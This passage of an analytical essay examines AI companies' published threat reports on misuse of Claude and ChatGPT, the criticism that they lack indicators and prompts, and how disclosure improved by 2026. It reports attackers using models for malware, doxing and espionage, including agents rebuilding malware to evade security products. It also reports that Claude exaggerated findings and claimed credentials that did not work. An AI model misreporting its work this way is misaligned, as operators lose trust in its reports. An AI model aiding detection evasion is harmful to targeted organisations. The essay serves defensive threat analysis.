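Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's annual study of data breaches, includes its own analysis of Anthropic's data. Fewer than 2.5% of the observed techniques were rare, meaning at most one known piece of software used each. The median technique already had 55 known examples.

So the novice could probably have found existing malware that did much of the same work. But adapting a tool is harder than finding one, and security software is more likely to recognise well-known malware. Verizon concludes that AI mainly automates and scales familiar techniques, and that this lowers the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. It also warns that its assessment could soon be out of date.

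In their academic review *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) similarly find that attackers use language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. Their finding rests on misuse reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published in 2024 and 2025, including the April post, so it is not independent confirmation. The review also mentions a July 2026 ransomware operation, which it describes as the first documented case run entirely by a language model.

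In September 2026, Anthropic likewise wrote that none of the cyber operations in its latest report depended on an entirely new technique. Some still did serious damage. A French-speaking hacktivist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a doxing platform, loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data and published it on the dark web.

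That platform resembles the novice's doxing suite, but in this case Anthropic could identify stolen data and affected organisations. Anthropic also says that campaigns like this would previously have required a team. This is still an estimate of what one person could have done without AI, and the hacktivist may have been a much better programmer than the 2025 novice.

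## What outsiders made of the report, and what they could use from it

The technology and security press mostly repeated Anthropic's account of the four cases. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* added that OpenAI and Meta had disrupted influence operations the year before, and that in January 2025 Microsoft had sued ten members of a foreign group over a scheme to bypass the protections on its Azure OpenAI service. Neither Security Boulevard nor The Hacker News reported any checks of its own. Security Boulevard was also less cautious than Anthropic, writing that the novice's use of Claude "worked" although Anthropic had reported no test of the malware.

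The AI Incident Database filed all four cases as one entry, Incident 1054, so anyone counting entries will count four unrelated actors as one incident. The editors attached five reports: Anthropic's post, a blog post by security researcher Thomas Roccia and three news articles, one of which relayed coverage from The Hacker News. None comes from X or from Meta, Facebook's owner, the two companies best placed to confirm that the fake accounts existed.

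The entry both understates and overstates the harm. According to its summary, Anthropic could not confirm "downstream deployment". That is true of three cases, but the influence operation was already running on Facebook and X. The entry also lists camera owners and job seekers among the groups allegedly harmed, though Anthropic had not confirmed harm to either.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for which a panel of experts graded seven AI companies, next cited the post as evidence of openness. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, listed it as Anthropic's one "comprehensive misuse report". OpenAI had seven entries, which appear to include one report twice. Anthropic got an A- for information sharing, the highest grade in that category, but the category also covers matters other than threat reports, such as whether companies publish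 the standing instructions they give their models. The listing does not assess whether the post's four cases are accurate.

In a later evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with publishing such reports regularly, but found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents. According to the same sheet, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must report the timeline of a serious incident, the harm caused, the model's involvement and the root cause to the authorities, with a first report due within 2 to 15 days. The April cases might not count as serious incidents under the code, but its requirements show how much a voluntary report can leave out. Anthropic's post has no timeline and doesn't explain why its safeguards didn't stop the work.

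### What defenders were missing

Roccia made the most specific criticism in SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), calling the report "super interesting" but saying it lacked what threat analysts need to act.

The biggest gap was that Anthropic gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as a web domain, a file's fingerprint or an account name) that let others recognise the same actor. Roccia also noted that the report lacked information about the credentials in the camera case and the industries the job scammers targeted, and any code or server details for the malware. The longer report on the influence operation included screenshots and examples of content, but no account names.

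Security teams that read the post learned that such misuse happens, but it contained nothing they could search for. Account names would have let outside researchers study the influence network, and a file fingerprint would have let a company search its computers for the novice's malware. If Anthropic had named the firms that the scammers impersonated, job applicants could have been on their guard.

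### Prompts as indicators

To Roccia, the report's most important omission was the prompts, the text the actors typed to Claude. Roccia argues that prompts should count as indicators too, because they are the main way to get a language model to help with an attack. By October 2025, Roccia had named the idea "Indicator of Prompt Compromise", according to the AI Security Podcast's *How Microsoft Uses AI for Threat Intelligence & Malware Analysis* (2025). The podcast introduces Roccia as a senior security researcher at Microsoft, though the blog post was a personal view.

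A file fingerprint works by exact match, so changing one byte of the file is enough to evade it. Prompts are even easier to change, since anyone can ask for the same thing in other words. NOVA, an open-source tool that Roccia built, can therefore search a prompt for keywords or text patterns, compare its meaning with a known example, or have a language model evaluate it. Analysts combine these tests into rules, much as they already write rules to recognise malicious files.

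Anthropic had not published the prompts, so Roccia guessed them from the case descriptions, with help from AI models, and then wrote rules to match. Roccia calls these guesses assumptions. The rules may catch requests like the guessed ones, but nobody outside Anthropic can test whether they would have caught the real ones. They could also flag many innocent people, such as recruiters who want help with job adverts.

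Even genuine prompts would help only organisations that can see prompts, such as other AI companies or a business that monitors its own chatbot. They would not help X, which sees only the finished post, or a job seeker, who sees only the message.

Others have started to take up the idea. dogesec, which writes about threat intelligence, credits Roccia with it and presents it as an extension of ordinary indicators. Roccia has also launched PromptIntel, a platform for submitting and verifying real malicious prompts, according to 1001rss' *CTI Session*. If AI companies contributed to it, analysts would no longer need to guess at the prompts.

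### Reasons for holding details back

In its April post, Anthropic gave reasons for publishing but none for leaving out indicators. Jacob Klein addressed the omission seven months later, after similar complaints about another report. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that Anthropic shares indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to share them with the general public, and he did not explain why.

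Anthropic (2025) also wrote in August that it shared indicators of misuse with third-party safety teams. The April post mentions no such sharing, so it is unclear whether Facebook and X received the list of fake accounts. If they did, private sharing may have achieved most of what publication could in this case, because the platforms can remove accounts without the public's help.

Private channels have limits, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement would probably not cover a job scam in Eastern Europe, because the Future of Life Institute notes that it covers only national security and public safety risks. The institute also notes that details of how the agreement is used are unclear.

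Other people have argued that indicators go stale. AI Paper Delta's *Anthropic’s paper smells like bullshit*, a summary of an online discussion, includes the point that state-backed hackers replace their servers quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic described an extreme version of this problem, in which a Russian espionage actor had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until they did not. Anthropic published indicators for that actor anyway, which makes sense because an organisation can still search its past records for an old domain name to look for a break-in it missed.

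Privacy and safety are stronger reasons to withhold prompts. A prompt may contain victims' personal data, and other people could learn to bypass Claude's safeguards from one that succeeded. Anthropic did not make these arguments in April, but Guru and colleagues later anonymised their data on banned accounts to prevent readers from identifying the actors. Neither concern explains why Anthropic left out dates and the number of accounts, since readers could not use them to identify anyone or learn a technique.

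### Public service or marketing

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted in August that Anthropic's second threat report also lacked technical indicators such as IP addresses or prompts. The complaints grew much stronger in November, after Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and breached a small number of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

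Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report would normally contain, including domains, file fingerprints, the addresses behind phishing emails and recommendations for defenders. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, which quotes djnn at length, points out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for another group it believed was using language models. The critics were right about what was missing, and most of it is missing from the April post too.

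Their doubts about how much Claude did were less well supported. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would do what attackers want 90% of the time when everyone else has to struggle with them. His question is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence about this attack. Anthropic had also been fairly open about the limits of what Claude did. It reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software around Claude and reviewed its results between steps.

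Later cases make the claim easier to believe. In September 2026, Anthropic described a breach in which attackers took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the November attacks but wanted to know where the model failed and how often people had to step in. She also asked for prompts and code samples. The same details about the April cases would have helped outsiders judge how much the novice needed Claude.

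Some critics attacked Anthropic's motives instead. The security professional Daniel Card called the November report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that open-source models would face crippling regulation. LeCun was not neutral, since Meta released open models itself.

The research firm Forrester defends AI companies' threat reports in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It agrees that publishing them "is marketing", because the companies want customers to trust them and the reports show them detecting and stopping abuse. But it mainly argues that the reports contain evidence nobody else has, since only the company that runs a model can see attempts to abuse it. Forrester also considers it unfair to expect AI developers to write like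 the top security vendors.

Forrester suggests that security chiefs use the reports to brief their boards and defend their budgets. A report can serve that purpose without any indicators, but an analyst like Roccia needs indicators to search for. This may partly explain why people disagree about how useful the reports are.

A marketing motive can affect which cases a company chooses and how it presents them, though it doesn't make a case false. If only Anthropic can see the conversations, as Forrester's point about unique access suggests, its reports are valuable, but readers have to take much of what it says on trust. Anthropic therefore has good reason to publish whatever outsiders can check.

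### What had changed by 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing much of what Roccia had asked for. Its report that month gave indicators for many of the cases, including domains, IP addresses, Telegram groups and fake social media accounts. For the French network of fake news sites, it published a sample of the sites and a technical identifier that tied them to one account, and made the full list available separately. It also named companies, including LKM Company in France and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Turkey. It rated its influence cases on the Breakout Scale.

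Outsiders can check some of the report's evidence. Anthropic pointed to a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. It compared a surveillance platform with a leaked company brochure that Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had written about in 2023. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on a method the Russian espionage actor used to attack hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. The investigators who tipped Anthropic off about the Central African operation also independently confirmed the identities of people in the network.

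Anthropic also disclosed details that partly fit Roccia's idea of prompt indicators: the French network's prompts always specified the same data format, exact character limits and three to four internal links per article. Another AI company could search for that pattern without seeing a complete prompt.

The change came after the criticism, but the critics didn't necessarily cause it. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Publishing indicators doesn't guarantee that journalists will use them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarised the September report much as the press had summarised the April one.

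OpenAI was also fairly open about its evidence in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). It had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators criticised American data centres and tariffs. Its report included screenshots of posts on X and some of the hashtags, and placed the activity in Category One on the Breakout Scale, with little or no observable engagement. X also appeared to have suspended a group of related accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment. The influence case in Anthropic's 2025 report lacks this kind of outside confirmation.

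OpenAI did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned. It also had a stake in the subject, because it depends on data centres and because some of the fake accounts on X spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. To its credit, it called the underlying debate legitimate and found no sign that the operations had shifted public opinion.

### Five questions to ask of a threat report

The table applies five questions to the April 2025 post. For comparison, the last column gives examples from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

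| Question | April 2025 | September 2026 example |
|---|---|---|
| How did the company find it? | Three tools, with no details for each case | Outside investigators' tip led to the Central African operation |
| How many accounts? | One in the camera case, no number for the others | Four in the Russian state-media case |
| How long did it last? | No dates | Hacktivist worked for a month on stolen access keys |
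| What harm did it do? | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts in one case, nothing confirmed in the others | Attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company |
| What can others check? | Screenshots and sample content from the influence operation | Domains, account names and published posts |

In 2026, Anthropic still gave incomplete information about how long operations lasted. It said it detected signs of coordination in the French network on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. But the report describing the network covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If Anthropic noticed the network on the day of those articles, it took at least eleven weeks to shut the account down. The date may instead be when the articles appeared, and then readers still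 don't know how long the network ran before Anthropic noticed it.
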